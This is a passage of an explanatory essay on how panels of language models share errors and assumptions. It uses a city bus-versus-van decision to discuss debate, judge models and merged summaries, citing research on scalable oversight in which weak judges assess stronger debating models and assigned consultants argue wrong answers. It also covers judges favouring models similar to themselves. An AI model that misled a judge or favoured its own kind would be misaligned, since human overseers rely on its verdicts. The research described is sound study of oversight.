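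Models also share errors because some wrong answers attract any reader with incomplete knowledge. The Philadelphia question has one, and readers can choose it without copying each other. In the Colombian test, models tended to pick a concrete and plausible option when the right answer was "both" or "none of the above". Kohli's models chose the label "contradiction" too readily. It was correct for 16.5% of the items but made up 51% of the wrong labels on the items that every model missed.

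Shared knowledge cannot fully explain why models agree. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, yet some pairs of models chose the same letter much more often than chance would predict, with a chance-corrected agreement of up to 0.35. The researchers attribute this to similar built-in tendencies. A simpler possibility is that the models react to the same feature of a string, such as a capital B.

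### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

Differences in question difficulty alone can make independent models look correlated. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and two models are each right on 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent within each group. Each model is wrong on 30% of the whole test, so if we ignored difficulty, we would expect both to be wrong on 9% of questions. They are both wrong on about 15%, which gives a correlation of 0.30 between their errors.

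Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that agreement is excessive only relative to some assumption about how independent models would behave. Whether it appears excessive also depends on which models and questions a researcher includes. If the assumption lets difficulty vary by question, much of the apparent excess can disappear. In the extreme, a researcher could call the 51 items that all nine judges missed "very hard for models" and declare the judges independent.

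Measuring difficulty separately from the models' errors avoids that circularity. Kohli measured it by disagreement among the human annotators. Shuffling each model's errors among items with similar human disagreement kept the effect of this difficulty but removed any other connection between the models' errors. The average correlation then fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a sentence can be easy for people and hard for models. But these results rule out the explanation that the models failed together only where people also could not agree.

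Difficulty also cannot easily explain Kim and colleagues' result. A hard question makes two models likely to be wrong, but it doesn't make them likely to choose the same wrong option out of three unless that option is more attractive than the other wrong ones.

Faulty answer keys may partly explain why more accurate models appear to make more similar errors. When the key is wrong, models that know the correct answer will all give it, and the test will record a shared error. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched 5,984 questions from MMLU, an exam that both of Kim and colleagues' leaderboards drew on, to an earlier re-annotation, which had flagged 6.25% of them as faulty. Faulty questions would matter most for the best models, because they could account for more than half the errors of a model marked wrong on 10% of questions but only a small part of the errors of one marked wrong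 on 40%.

Where researchers have checked, faulty answer keys explain only part of the correlation. Fortuna and Bertalanič's audit flagged 5.5% of the Fermi problems, and removing them changed the average error that models shared on each problem by only about 5%. Of the five questions every model missed in the Colombian test, one referred to a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous and one concerned a disputed doctrine. The other two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, so the models' answers to those look like real errors. Five questions out of 305 are also far too few to explain why the vote did so much worse than a vote of independent models would.

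These explanations have different consequences for someone relying on a panel. If models fail together because a question is hard, the vote fails too, and attributing the errors to difficulty doesn't make the panel more reliable. If they only appear to fail together because the answer key is wrong, the panel was right and the measured correlation between their errors is too high.

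## When disagreement hides a shared assumption

To count shared errors, researchers need an answer key. There is no answer key for whether a city should give up its buses, so a reader can only compare the panel members' answers with one another. That comparison does not reveal an error that every member makes, even if the members disagree sharply about everything else.

### How the common error cancels

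Suppose each member of the bus panel estimates how many millions the city would save per year by switching to vans. Member *i*'s estimate has four parts:

*x*ᵢ = *T* + *b* + *f*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

Here *T* is the true saving, *b* is the bias that all members share, *f*ᵢ is the effect of the member's frame, and *e*ᵢ is noise, which varies from run to run. Subtracting one member's estimate from another's gives

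*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ = (*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ) + (*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ)

Both *T* and *b* cancel out. Variance depends only on distances from the panel's mean, which also contains *T* + *b*, so the shared bias doesn't affect the variance either.

The disabled passenger estimates a saving of 2 million, the engineer 5 million and the budget officer 8 million. All three rely on the question's forecast that ridership will fall by 30%. If ridership holds steady, the city will need more vans and drivers than they assume, and each estimate is 6 million too high.

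| | Estimate (millions) | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled passenger | 2 | −4 |
| Engineer | 5 | −1 |
| Budget officer | 8 | 2 |
| Mean | 5 | −1 |
| Variance | 6 | 6 |

The members seemed to disagree only about how much the city would save. After the correction, two of the three expect it to lose money, but the variance is the same. The city would see the numbers 2, 5 and 8 whatever the value of *b*. Adding members does not help, because a larger panel only gives a more precise estimate of *T* + *b*.

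Real errors can change each estimate by a different amount. If each saving were proportional to the predicted fall in ridership, and ridership fell by 15% instead of 30%, the corrected estimates would be 1, 2.5 and 4, and the variance would drop from 6 to 1.5. But the city sees only the original estimates, and it can't tell from their spread that the corrected ones would be different.

The same thing happens when members choose among options. One might keep the buses, another might combine buses with vans, and a third might switch to vans. All three disagree, but they are all choosing how to respond to falling ridership, and none of them has asked whether the city could win its passengers back.

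### Why debate may not help

In the simplest mathematical models of group discussion, each member moves part of the way towards the others' average. Opinions therefore stay within the group's starting range, so a panel whose opinions start between 2 and 8 can never reach −1.

Real models sometimes do leave that range. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had three copies of a model diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms. Over five rounds, each copy read one neighbour's latest answer and revised its own. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of the correct disease often rose above the highest value that any copy had given at the start. To explain this, Pokharel and Dantu add a second pull, towards a belief that belongs to the model itself and that they call its anchor, *a*:

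new *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + α(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) + β(*a* − *x*ᵢ)

The pull toward the other panelist's estimate has strength α, and the pull toward the model's anchor has strength β. Suppose the passenger, at 2, reads the engineer's estimate of 5, and the anchor is −1. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.5, the passenger moves to 2 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 1.1, which is below every starting estimate.

For Llama, this equation explained 44% of the variation in how opinions changed in runs not used to fit it, compared with about 5% for plain averaging. It did slightly worse than averaging for Qwen3-32B and far worse for gpt-oss-20b, so not every model has an anchor that matters. The evidence also comes from only ten diseases.

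An anchor improves the panel's answer only if the model's own belief is better than what the members first wrote. Members of a same-model panel presumably have similar anchors, so if the model tends to assume that bus ridership is falling everywhere, debate will pull them towards that assumption. *The Deliberative Illusion* reports that final positions in discussions of ethics and news stayed close to what the underlying models already favoured. Discussion also erased up to 72% of the facts that mattered most to an issue, and the lost facts could easily include one that casts doubt on a shared premise.

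### Where shared assumptions come from

A shared assumption can enter a panel through the wording of the question, the source material, the models' common training, or the person who chose the frames.

| Source | Example in the bus panel | What the city could vary |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | "Given that ridership will fall by 30%, should the city switch to vans?" | The question |
| Source material | The 200-page cost model leaves out the van drivers' wages | The documents |
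| Common training | Members take it for granted that most passengers will book online | The models, in part |
| Choice of frames | Every frame weighs vans against buses, and none asks why passengers are leaving | Who chooses the frames |

The shared bias is then the sum of four parts, one from each source. Mixing models leaves three parts unchanged, because every model still gets the same question, documents and set of frames. It also leaves any bias the models all learned from the same text, so only habits peculiar to one model become differences between members.

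Suppose 4 of the 6 million come from the forecast and the other 2 from the model's tendency to overestimate online bookings. If the engineer runs on a model without this tendency, the engineer's estimate falls from 5 million to 3 million, which is still 4 million too high. The other two estimates stay at 2 million and 8 million, each still 6 million too high. The reader also can't tell whether the engineer's lower figure comes from the frame or the model, unless the city runs every frame on both models.

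Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on the risks of using many similar AI systems, makes the same point about systems that only appear to be built on different models. It recommends treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign when a case is ambiguous or new. That is sensible, but it would not catch a panel whose members choose three different options based on the same wrong forecast.

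The choice of frames is easy to overlook because the person who chooses them rarely appears in the transcript. A transport official who sees the problem as a choice of vehicle will tend to pick frames that compare vehicles. The bus drivers' union might pick frames that start from fares or how often the buses run. If the city asked each of them to write three frames and ran the two sets separately, it could spot a premise that only one set of answers relied on.

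### False premises in questions and documents

Language models often accept a false premise when the question takes it for granted. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested this with about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, each worded in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article proving the claim with citations. Models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37 to 70% when the wording was strongest. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points.

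The models were those available in December 2025, so current ones may do better. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers that supported false claims, and in 57% of them the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning, so the problem may not be ignorance. A panel that can see its members' reasoning should therefore search it for doubts missing from the final answers.

The strongest wordings, such as an instruction to write an article proving a claim, resemble a frame that assigns a side. A member that must argue for the vans may likewise be especially unlikely to question a premise that helps its case. Its opponent has good reason to attack that premise, but neither side gains from attacking one that both rely on. For example, the member defending the buses might dispute the ridership forecast, while both sides accept that the city has to cut its transport budget.

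*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tests one small model, Minerva-7B, on 25 facts, changing only how each question introduces a falsehood. The model was wrong on 18 of the 25 when the wording presupposed the falsehood, and on 3 under a wording that the paper labels "false premise". Across all five wordings, the correct answer was readable in the model's internal activity in 25 of its 29 errors. A same-model panel could therefore unanimously repeat a falsehood that each member would have rejected under another wording.

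Models accept unsupported numbers particularly easily because they can calculate with them. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) took school arithmetic problems and added statements that the original problems did not support. When the added statement was that Jones was born in Ohio and the answer had to be a total in dollars, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the statement was instead that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42. Across the four models tested, answers called the question unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the added statement included a usable number.

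Madiraju points out that this isn't necessarily a mistake, since a cooperative listener normally accepts what the asker stipulates. If the city wants to know what follows from a 30% fall in ridership, the members should use that figure. But the city would be wrong to treat their answers as support for the forecast.

False documents can do as much damage as false questions. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) ran three-member debates in which zero, one, two or all three members read a false passage relevant to the question. They used passages that two judge models had confirmed as misleading, so these are close to worst cases. When all three members had read one, the debate was 16 to 45 percentage points less accurate than a single answer from a model that had read none.

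Debate recovered part of the loss when most members were misinformed, beating a vote among equally misinformed answers by up to 24 points. Debate probably helped because the models knew things that contradicted the passages. Models are less likely to know anything that contradicts a forecast for one city's buses. With only one misinformed member, debate never did significantly better than a vote.

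This complicates the advice to give every member the whole file, because any mistake in the file then reaches every member. An easy partial remedy is to add a sentence to the prompts warning that the extra information may be unreliable. When all the members had read the false passage, the warning raised the accuracy of Becker and colleagues' votes by up to 18 points, and it did not measurably lower accuracy when the passage was true. A separate member that listed unsupported claims just before the vote, after the others had given their answers, never raised accuracy.

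Mixing models can help to some extent, since some are far more likely than others to accept a false premise. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested an on-device model on 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that do not exist. The model made up an answer 69% of the time, 42 to 62 points more often than the other models in the comparison. In a panel of three copies of this model, replacing two with other models would probably produce some objections. But if the better models object more often to everything, the improvement comes from using better models rather than from mixing them. In a digital forensics test that Becker and colleagues cite, most models confirmed an examiner's reading of file timestamps that rested on an unsupported claim about Windows 10, even though they had the knowledge to object.

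### Shared defaults on open questions

The evidence for assumptions that come from common training is less direct, and consists mostly of cases in which models produce the same ideas when many others would do. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and had each model answer each prompt 50 times. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated texts score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a prompt was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to advertise a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce real diversity.

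Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they score high even when their ideas differ, as when one compares time to a river and the other compares it to a thief. In the paper's analysis, pairs of answers with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains, but less than the raw scores suggest.

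The strongest evidence of a common default comes from this critical study itself. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of them, compared with 90.2% of the answers they re-examined from the original study. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Neither study has a reliable human comparison, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be no more repetitive than the people whose writing they learned from.

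A panel can inherit a default even if people share it. In August 2026, Anthropic described 30 agents, all running on the same model, that started building a game at the same moment. Each had to name its branch, a separate line of work in shared code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". When another group had to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, but they still ran into the same failures on similar projects. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

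Models from different companies can also have the same default. *Every AI model has the same “controversial” take on humans* (2026), from the model-comparison website ModelCompare, asked 12 current models from ten companies for their most controversial opinion of humans, three times each. Of the 35 answers, 29 expressed roughly the same view, that people believe what their group believes and invent the reasons afterwards. The test was small and informal, and it defined this view broadly enough to include a remark that people make convenience look like principle.

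These defaults matter to a panel because of what they leave out. If every member's first idea about half-empty buses is a smaller vehicle, the members may disagree about its size and never mention the timetable. None of the defaults is a false premise, and a popular branch name does no harm.

### Assigned and authentic dissent among people

Management researchers faced this problem long before language models. In *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969), Richard Mason introduced a method now known as dialectical inquiry and tried it on strategic planning at RMK Abrasives. He wanted a method that would expose a plan's assumptions and suggest better ones. Planners list the plan's assumptions, build a counterplan on different ones, and have the two sides debate the same data in front of the managers. *Assumptional Analysis* later turned this into a procedure for uncovering assumptions,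 analysing their effects and challenging them.

The main alternative is devil's advocacy, in which someone criticises the plan without having to offer another. In the bus case, a devil's advocate would criticise the vans. Under dialectical inquiry, someone would have to assume that more frequent buses attract passengers, then use the same cost table to work out what the city should do.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus discussion in a laboratory experiment. Both methods produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using either method also did better on both measures than their average member. Fjermestad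 (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies published since Mason's. Case and field studies, mostly with practising managers, supported dialectical inquiry, while experiments, mostly with students, favoured devil's advocacy.

People also respond differently to a sincere critic than to one assigned to disagree. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments on this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, participants discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive, and all initially favoured a low sum. The other people's messages were scripted, and in some groups one of them argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, but participants who faced the sincere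 dissenter considered both sides more evenly, while those who faced the devil's advocate thought of more arguments for the view they already held.

The second experiment, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), included a devil's advocate who was known to believe the assigned position. Even so, only sincere dissent led participants to come up with more solutions and more creative ones. Nemeth's explanation is that a role-player shows no courage or conviction and cannot be persuaded to change position.

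Assigned dissent can be useful even when group members already disagree. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) studied groups of three that repeatedly decided how to divide money between two alternatives. Groups were less inclined to stick with a losing choice when their members had started with different preferences and one of them also played devil's advocate.

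How much of this applies to a panel of models depends on why each method works. Dialectical inquiry works partly because someone lists the assumptions, changes one and works out the consequences. None of these steps requires conviction, so a model can follow them if prompted. But copies of one model share the same training, so they lack the years of different experience that managers draw on to find assumptions.

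Nemeth's results depend on what listeners knew about the speaker, since the arguments were the same in every condition. Courage and the hope of changing someone's mind are human matters, and nothing in an unsigned message shows a model whether a prompt assigned the message's position. Assigned dissent can still affect models. One adversarial member roughly doubled the accuracy of the GPT-4.1 groups that Li and colleagues tested on scattered facts. But Batra and colleagues found that models gave the same message more or less weight depending on how the prompt described its author, so a label such as "devil's advocate" might weaken an argument for models too. A researcher could test this by giving models the same objection to the forecast and telling only some of them that its author had been asked to object.

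Nemeth's finding may apply directly to the councillor who reads the panel's answers. She knows that the software assigned every position, so she may find it easy to dismiss the one she dislikes.

### Listing the premises

One way to look for a shared assumption is to ask each member what must be true for its answer to hold, and then see which premises appear on every list. The budget officer might list the price of fuel, the passenger wheelchair access, and the engineer the speed of traffic on the main roads, while all three list the forecast that ridership will fall.

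Keeping only the premises that appear on every member's list is fragile, because a premise is lost if one member omits it as too obvious. It is safer to collect every premise that appears on any list, then check separately whether each answer depends on it. Most will be harmless, such as the premise that the city will still have roads. A premise is worth pursuing if a member's position would change were it false.

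Models are poor at judging premises, even when asked directly. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses real questions from Reddit users, half of which contain a false presupposition. When asked whether the premises were sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave an average score of 0.93 to questions with sound premises and 0.84 to those with a false one. A list of premises is therefore more useful as a checklist for a person than as a verdict.

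Instructions to check premises can also backfire. Madiraju told one small model to start by labeling each question as one to answer, ask about or reject. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. Madiraju tested only one prompt on one model, but the result is a reason for the city to test such an instruction before relying on it.

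The most important premise may also be missing from the text, since *Silent Dissent* found that a model can represent a premise internally without stating it. When Madiraju removed a necessary step from worked solutions, judge models still accepted 78 to 99% of them. Accepting them is defensible if a reader can infer the step, but the result suggests that a model asked to find what an argument leaves out may fill the gap without reporting it.

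### Removing or reversing a premise

Once the city suspects a premise, it can run the panel again without it. Each member should start from a fresh prompt, because models tend to stick to an earlier answer they can see. If the new question says that ridership will stay the same, and the estimates fall from 2, 5 and 8 million to −4, −1 and 2 million, then the forecast was adding 6 million to each estimate.

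The comparison needs several runs. If a member's estimates vary with a standard deviation of *s*, and the city runs each version of the question *n* times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

*s*√(2/*n*)

With *s* = 2 million and *n* = 8, this is 1 million. A change of 6 million would stand out, but a change of 1 million could easily be due to chance.

This test measures how much the answers depend on the forecast, not whether the forecast is right. Members that accepted a fall of 30% will probably accept steady ridership just as readily. A third version that deletes the forecast is useful, but the members may then fall back on an assumption from their training, such as that bus travel is in decline. The test also requires someone to suspect the premise first.

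Rewording the whole question may make less common ideas appear more often without adding new ones. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid the metaphor that most language models would produce, or to write as a poet known for startling images. Among the answers the researchers could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not increase significantly.

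### Planting a false premise

The city can test how much weight to give a panel's silence by adding a statement it knows to be false and counting how many members object. For example, it might change the number of buses in the file from 120 to 210 but leave in another page that lists all 120. If all three members use the wrong number without comment, their failure to question the forecast is very little evidence that the forecast is sound.

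Suppose the city thinks there is a 20% chance that the forecast is wrong. If the panel objects to 30% of planted falsehoods and never to a true statement, the chance that the forecast is wrong after the panel has accepted it is

(0.2 × 0.7)/(0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

With a panel that catches 90% of planted falsehoods, the chance would fall to about 2%.

The calculation works only if the planted statement is about as hard to catch as the real one. Madiraju's results suggest that the planted statement should be a number the members need, since models object more often to false details they can't use. Even then, a wrong bus count that contradicts another page is easier to catch than a forecast that nothing in the file contradicts, so the score will probably overstate how well the panel catches real errors. Current models may also recognise the planted statement as a test. The city must discard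 all the answers from these runs, because the false number may have affected them even where no member mentioned it.

### Bringing in something from outside

Unlike the other tests, an outside measurement does not rely on models that may share the assumption. If an independent estimate of the saving is *y*, the panel's mean minus *y* estimates the shared bias, provided that the frame effects and the noise roughly average out. In the bus example, an accurate outside estimate of −1 million gives a shared bias of 5 − (−1) = 6 million.

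Nobody can measure next year's ridership yet, but the city can compare its forecasters' earlier predictions with what happened, count passengers for a few weeks, or try the vans in one district. These checks cost far more than running another panel, and each covers only a narrow question. A November count, for example, is weak evidence about summer ridership.

An outside reader is cheaper and can question things that nobody planned to measure. After the Catholic Church abolished the traditional position of devil's advocate in 1983, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, one of Mother Teresa's fiercest critics, to argue against her sainthood. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant, but Spirituality & Health suggests that it probably led to closer scrutiny of the evidence.

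The outsider also has to be independent of the assumption. If the city asks a consultant who accepts half of the forecast's error and estimates a saving of 2 million, the comparison reveals a bias of only 3 million. A bus driver who sees how full the morning buses are may be a better choice than another transport expert. The driver should read the question and the file before seeing any of the panel's answers.

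## Judges, summaries and the human reader

A panel's answers are useful only once somebody acts on them. In the bus example, that person is a councillor with an hour to spare and no training in transport. She can watch two members debate and pick a winner, let a judge model choose, read a merged report, or read all the answers herself. With any of these methods, she could miss something the members got right.

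### A judge who has not read the file

Suppose the councillor has not read the 200-page file, and one model tells her that vans will save money. She can question it, but she doesn't know enough to ask about anything it leaves out. A second model assigned to defend the buses will search the file for what the first one omitted. Assigning sides ensures that this search happens, even if both models would otherwise recommend vans.

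Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the idea on reading comprehension. The debaters could read a science-fiction story, typically about 7,000 tokens long. The judge could not read the story, but saw a question about it and two answers, one of them right. Each debater defended one answer for three rounds and could quote the story, and software marked the quotations that appeared in it. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model defends one answer, the wrong one half of the time, and replies to the judge's questions.

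| | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered more than half of the points the judge lost by not seeing the story.

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing one. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more, but more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Human judges did no better when they could question the debaters. When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had picked weak quotations.

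These results depend on the quotation check. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a debater could invent a different plot and the judge would have no way to find out. A city that copies the design should make its debaters cite pages and use software to confirm that the quoted words appear on them.

### When nothing is hidden from the judge

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks with 128 questions each. The debaters were instances of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the debaters and the judge had the same information.

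Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. A judge answering alone is a harder baseline. On tasks with an article hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than alone, though judges did best when they could read the article themselves. On text-only tasks without a hidden article, one judge gained slightly from debate, one showed no clear difference, and the weakest and strongest did better alone. These models are now old, but it is plausible that the councillor should still read the relevant pages herself if she has time.

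Kenton and colleagues also studied debates in which one side defended the answer it would have given anyway. When that answer was wrong, judges noticed the error much more often if an opponent argued against it than if a consultant presented the answer alone. When the answer was right, having an opponent made judges somewhat less accurate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for these mixed results. In its experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic decided whether to agree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong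 solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

The judge did about as well when Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds of rebuttal and left a single critique. So the city could start with one answer and one critique, and add more rounds only if they change the councillor's verdict for a good reason.

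### Judges with opinions of their own

People who judge a debate usually have a view before it starts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Either two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, citing sources, or a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side.

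Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it at about 60%. Participants with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that gap came from consultants misleading them. When a consultant argued for a wrong answer against a participant who had started with the right one, the participant switched to the wrong answer about half the time. For sceptical participants, the difference between the two procedures could be due to chance.

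*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 507 people and ten little-known topics in science and technology. About half of the participants in each condition started with a false belief about their topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among participants who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who had a consultant. Guessing would score 50%, so most of the debate group's gain only brought it up to chance.

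Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When the researchers grouped participants' answers and counted votes, accuracy after the debate was 62.5%. Weighting the votes by confidence raised it to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

The results for model judges were mixed. When judges had no beliefs planted in their prompts, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also planted true or false beliefs in some judges' prompts and had them deliberate in threes. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When they didn't have to agree, a judge that was the only one with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that was the only one with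 a wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time.

Panels of seven judges running on different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they deliberated. The judges also had different personas, which may explain part of the gain. For a panel of identical judges, separate votes seem safer than a discussion.

### When both debaters accept the same false premise

In all the experiments with two opposed sides, one of the two answers was right, but in a debate about buses both sides may be wrong. If both debaters accept a mistaken forecast that ridership will fall by 30%, the councillor can follow every argument, choose the better case and still make a bad decision. A quotation check would not catch the mistake, because the forecast is in the file.

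Suppose the forecast has an 80% chance of being right, and neither plan suits the city if the forecast is wrong. A judge who picks the better plan 90% of the time when the forecast is right makes a good decision 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time. A perfect judge would do so only 80% of the time. Better debaters can raise the judge's rate from 72% to as much as 80%, but no higher unless one of them challenges the forecast.

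A critic that shares the proposer's mistake lacks the advantage that Elasky and colleagues found necessary. If it is free to agree, it will endorse the plan, and the councillor will hear two models recommend it. If its prompt requires an objection, it has to attack something else, perhaps a sound part of the plan. The councillor may find that objection weak and become more confident in the plan. The city should at least let the judge reject both sides, since a judge who must choose between two plans cannot say that the question was wrong.

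### Model judges and familiar mistakes

If a model does the judging, its own mistakes affect who wins. Goel and colleagues, whose measure of similar errors appeared earlier, tested this with nine judges and 39 other models on 8,707 difficult exam questions. The models answered each question twice, once by choosing from a list and once in their own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each judge. The judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key.

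Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble good judges and deserve high marks. But after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

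This can happen even if the judge doesn't favour any name or style. Suppose a judge accepts any answer that matches its own, and the judge and two panel members each get 30 of 100 questions wrong. Member A gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 20 questions, and member B does so on 10. Each member correctly answers the rest of the questions that the judge gets wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted |
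|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Member B | 50 | 10 | 60 |

The members are equally accurate, but the judge rates A far higher. Removing the members' names, as councils do before their ranking round, would not change either total.

In a mixed panel, a judge from the same family as one member is therefore likely to favour that member. Kenton and colleagues saw a hint of this in their debates, where two Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest. When all the members are the same model and the judge is from that model's family, no member gains an advantage, but the judge will tend to accept the mistakes they all make. A judge from another company helps only to the extent that its errors differ from theirs. Goel and colleagues tested questions with correct answers, so their results do not show how strongly a judge prefers positions like its own on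 a contested question.

### What a merged text leaves out

A summariser has to omit something, and points that only one panel member made are the easiest to drop. They lack the repetition that makes other points look important, and they can look like digressions or contradict the position the summary takes.

Krishnan (2026), in *LLM councils show groupthink*, measured this loss on 16 open-ended prompts, half about strategy and half writing tasks. Three models answered each prompt, and Krishnan produced a final answer in three ways: a fourth model blended the answers, a council reviewed them before its chair merged them, or a picker chose one answer whole. A Claude Sonnet model split the original answers into separate ideas, and Krishnan grouped the ideas that meant the same thing. Two judges then rated the ideas without knowing which model had produced each one or whether it had survived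 into a final answer.

The blend kept 22% of the good ideas that only one model had, and the council kept 24%. The council kept about a third of the good ideas that several models shared. One lost idea was to recover damaged customer data by asking users to confirm doubtful entries, such as a delivery address, the next time they logged in.

The picker kept 37% of the good ideas that only one model had. This was more than either form of merging kept, but only slightly more than the third or so that picking one of three answers at random would keep. Oddly, the picker kept only 24% of the good ideas that several models shared, although an answer picked at random would contain any such idea at least two thirds of the time. Perhaps the matching missed ideas that were present, or, as Krishnan warns, there were too few shared ideas for a reliable percentage. The true survival rates may therefore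 be higher, and the evidence that councils favour shared ideas is weak.

Limited length could also explain much of the loss. If three answers contain ten ideas each, all different, and the merged text has room for ten, it must leave out at least two thirds. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) compares Krishnan's result to hidden-profile tasks, in which groups overlook facts that only one member knows. But in those tasks the group may never discuss the decisive facts, whereas Krishnan's merging models were given every idea and still left out most of the good ones.

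A rule that keeps only what most members report loses even more when the task is to find faults. If three members each have an independent 40% chance of noticing a particular flaw in the bus plan, at least one notices it 78% of the time, but two or more do so only 35% of the time, so a majority rule would catch the flaw less often than a single member would. It does protect against false alarms. If each member wrongly reports a given non-existent flaw 5% of the time, a full list includes it 14% of the time and a majority list less than 1%.

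*Reasoning Jury* (2026) found the same trade-off when panels of models looked for faulty steps in written reasoning. With a majority vote, 86 to 93% of the reported faults were real, but the panels found only 38 to 63% of the actual faults. Listing everything that any member reported kept most of the benefit of having several members. Deliberation scored better overall than the plain list in four of six panels and worse in the other two. The plain list contained duplicates and contradictions, which somebody would have to sort out.

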